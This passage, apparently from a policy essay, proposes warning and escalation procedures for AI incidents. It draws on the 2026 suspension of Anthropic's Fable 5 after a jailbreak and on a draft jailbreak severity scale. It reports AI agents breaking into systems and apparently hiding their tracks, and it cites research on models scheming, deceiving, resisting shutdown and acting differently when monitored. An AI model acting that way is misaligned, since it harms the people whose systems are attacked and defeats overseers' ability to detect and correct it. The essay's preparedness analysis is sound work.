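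| 4. Continuing danger | An agent threatens lives or essential services, or is running where its developer can't stop it | One hour to those in danger and the national cyber agency | Suspend the model's access to tools and networks; the agency tells likely targets which systems to disconnect |

The duty engineer could declare any level alone, but lowering it would require a second person.

The unauthorised messages that an OpenAI team noticed in late May would have reached Level 2. Someone would have had to pause the runs and explain the messages about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. That person might have reached the wrong explanation, so the scheme might not have prevented the attack. The Medicare breach would have reached Level 3. OpenAI had found it by 12 August, so the Australians would have received a phone call by 13 August instead of hearing on 10 September.

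The most expensive false alarms would probably come at Level 2. Suppose a pause costs $100,000 in idle computers and staff time, and a break-in would cause $10 million of harm. By the cost-loss rule, pausing is worthwhile if more than 1% of Level 2 signals would otherwise lead to a break-in.

### Practices that transfer badly

Nobody knows whether the real figure is above or below 1%. Tornado forecasters can adjust their thresholds using thousands of past warnings, but AI developers have very few incidents to learn from. Anthropic's review found three break-ins in about 141,000 runs. Even if the underlying rate never changed, three events would be compatible with a rate anywhere from about one in 16,000 runs to one in 230,000.

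The rate also changes, because developers keep replacing their models and safeguards. The danger of a given ability changes too, as other tools gain the same ability. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A model that could find the flaw just before then would have given attackers a new ability, but scanners now detect it.

This uncertainty matters most for expensive actions. If an engineer can read the strange messages for $200, the probability of harm needed to justify reading them falls to 0.002%, so she should almost certainly do it. Whether to withdraw a model from millions of users depends much more on the probability of harm, which nobody can estimate well.

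An AI model, unlike a river, might behave differently because it is being monitored. Gruetzemacher (2026) points to research in which AI systems schemed, deceived people and resisted shutdown. Sanger and Volz report in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* that agents in the Hugging Face attack appeared to conspire to hide their tracks. Fewer alarms could therefore mean that a model is behaving better or that it has become better at hiding what it does. People who deal with human opponents have long had this problem, and *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) draws on such experience from counter-terrorism and cybersecurity. Developers could keep some checks secret from their models and compare their own logs with records that the agents can't alter, such as those of outside networks.

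Hazard warning also usually assumes one territory with one authority. Each county below Oroville had a sheriff, but no single authority covers a Californian developer, an Australian victim and a European regulator. Chatham House, a British think tank, suggests that international bodies prepare protocols they can use without a new treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to market shocks caused by AI. This would help governments share information, but it would not let them order a foreign company to stop a model. A warning requires less authority than an order, however, and OpenAI did not need permission to phone the Australians.

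An agreed protective action may be the hardest feature of hazard warning to replace. People below a dam can walk uphill, and an organisation with a known flaw can fix it, but most warnings about AI don't lead to anything so specific. On 22 June 2026, agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that models capable of serious cyberattacks were months from being widely available. According to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*, the agencies conceded that their main advice was familiar, which was to install security updates faster and control who has access. This is good advice, but it gives a hospital little reason to act differently the day after the warning.

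Even less guidance exists for responding to an AI system that is already out of control. Gruetzemacher finds very little work on this and proposes a framework for containing such a system and limiting the damage. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), from the office of Congressman Ted Lieu, calls for a way to shut models down. A kill switch works only while the model is running on machines that someone controls, and somebody has to decide when to use it. The US government made a similar decision in June 2026 without an agreed procedure.

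### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that got around its safeguards. The times below are US Eastern and come mainly from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

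| June 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11th, evening | Amazon tells federal officials about the jailbreak, and at least five other companies call them that evening or the next morning |
| 12th, morning | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model |
| 12th, 13:00 | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12th, 17:21 | A written order reaches Anthropic |
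| 12th, about 22:00 | Users lose access |
| 26th | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30th | The government lifts the order |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the order, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The bureau used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

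The order did not explain the danger. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. In that report, Fable 5 found several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says every other model the company tried, including some much weaker ones, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but anyone with the report and access to those models could check it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed the report, also thought the government's response was out of proportion.

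Officials blame Anthropic's attitude. In Axios' *They screwed us*, a source familiar with the administration's thinking says the company at first refused to do anything and denied there was a real issue. A source close to Anthropic says the company did not refuse to resolve the matter.

If attackers could get the same help from other models that night, suspending Fable 5 prevented very little harm. On Friday, officials could not rule out that the jailbreak would unlock more dangerous abilities, which might have justified a pause of a day or two. That uncertainty is a poor reason for an 18-day suspension, since testing the same requests on other models should take hours.

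The government acted quickly, and users lost access about a day after Amazon's call and less than five hours after the written order, but this was not a warning procedure. There was no published threshold for which kind of jailbreak justified withdrawing a model. Nobody told potential victims of a cyberattack what the danger was or how to protect themselves. The restriction also fitted the available law better than the hazard, because an American could use the jailbreak as easily as a foreigner. An executive order signed ten days earlier had asked developers to give the government access to powerful models before release, but it did not settle how to withdraw a model already in use.

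Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale has five bands, from 0 to 4, and scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to attackers' existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0, whatever its other ratings. Reviewers may raise the calculated score but not lower it.

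Amazon's finding would probably score zero on the draft scale if Anthropic's tests are right. Since the company most affected by the suspension is helping to write the scale, independent experts should do the scoring. A procedure also needs to specify what a government should do at each level, and the draft doesn't. Anthropic has promised to begin countermeasures immediately for the most severe jailbreaks and to have a team watching its main reporting channels around the clock.

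### Proposals for a coordinated response

Mengesha proposes a public registry of "if-then" plans. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of its developer's control. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file standardised plans stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry would be used to find gaps and conflicts. A company with a good plan could receive government contracts or lighter regulation, and a company that failed to act when its trigger was met could forfeit a bond.

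Such a registry could have exposed the disagreement between Anthropic and the Commerce Department before June. Anthropic might have registered a plan to fix a narrow jailbreak while keeping the model available, and the department might have registered a plan to withdraw the model. They could then have argued over the difference for several weeks instead of on one Friday. Mengesha also cites climate experiments in which cooperation collapsed when participants did not know where a catastrophic threshold lay. This supports sharing triggers, though an experimental game leaves out most of what companies and governments care about.

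The bond could backfire, because a company that might lose money when it meets a trigger has a reason to choose one it will never meet. Linking rewards to the quality of the plans would help only if reviewers could tell when a trigger was too high. Mengesha does not promise that the registry would solve the problem, but suggests that openness about plans may improve coordination even without legal commitments. Sharing plans without those commitments would cost less to try.

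In RAND's main work on loss of control, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend, among other measures, that governments and developers foster strong safety cultures and build security into systems from the start. Both should reduce the number of emergencies, and a good safety culture makes employees more willing to raise an alarm. Outsiders can't easily check a company's culture, but a published record of how quickly its staff escalated planted incidents would give them better evidence of it.

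China can add AI to an existing emergency system. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Guidelines from September 2025 sort AI incidents into ten categories and four severity levels. They also follow the four phases of Chinese emergency management: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

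Zhang and colleagues recommend that China require developers of the most advanced models to maintain safety policies. Each policy would set out how the company tests for dangerous abilities, which results cross a threshold and what safeguards follow. This would strengthen prevention and monitoring, and China's single national system avoids some of the confusion over who is in charge, at least for Chinese companies. However, Zhang and colleagues compare their proposal more to fire-resistant building codes than to fire escapes. Ability thresholds would also have missed the three break-ins by Anthropic's models, because those break-ins took little skill. China would therefore still need the response plans that its guidelines call for.

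In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, 2026), Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, calls for a standing federal early-warning council. Every week, technical leaders from AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and new abilities. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was and what the government should do if it were true. Their classified assessment would go to one White House official with the power to order more tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president.

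The council would give someone outside OpenAI a chance to ask about the strange messages in May, and it would make one person responsible for the answer. Easterly says it would need no new agency or law. The council would be too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, which lasted from a Saturday to a Monday and could have fallen between two meetings. A classified assessment wouldn't reach most potential victims, so the council would need a way to issue public warnings.

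A group that looks for the most dangerous explanation every week could become alarmist. It could guard against this by giving each scenario a probability and later checking how often the scenarios came true, as weather forecasters do.

### What the sceptics get right

Sanger and Volz note that many computer scientists think warnings about AI are exaggerated. Comparing AI with a nuclear reactor can make its dangers seem better established than they are. This is a good reason not to borrow numbers and thresholds, but a weaker reason not to borrow procedures. The unread email in Australia and the messages that nobody escalated at OpenAI were organisational failures, which are worth fixing even if AI is less dangerous than a reactor.

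False alarms could also discredit later warnings. Research on tornado warnings is divided on whether this happens, and even a fairly pessimistic estimate of the effect justifies only a slightly higher threshold for issuing warnings. These findings may not apply to AI, where the audience includes a few officials who remember each episode. The suspension of Fable 5 is the closest case so far, but nobody has measured whether it made officials more sceptical. By September, Washington had done almost nothing substantive in response to calls to slow AI development. President Trump explained his lack of concern by saying he was more worried about losing to China.

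Exaggeration can also provoke too strong a response. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

A company could use an alert to damage a competitor. Amazon's motive in June is hard to judge, since harming Anthropic would also harm Amazon's investment in it. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic about the jailbreak first, as an honest researcher would, according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*. Officials don't need to determine the motive if they can test the claim. They could require whoever raises the alarm to share the evidence with the developer, and ask an independent laboratory whether older models can do the same thing. These steps would catch both rivals that exaggerate and developers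 that dismiss a real danger.

Governments can misuse alerts too. Leicht argues in *Locked Down* that hasty security measures tend to leave the state with more control over information and power, even when officials later partly reverse them. The June suspension lends some support to his argument. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime". The suspension also followed months of conflict in which Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, although a White House official says the Pentagon's dispute with the company was unrelated.

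This power would be more limited if the government had to publish the triggers for an order, give its reasons in writing, and renew the order after a few days or let it expire. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. Many warnings don't need such an order. For example, officials can tell a hospital to close a security flaw without deciding who may use an AI model.
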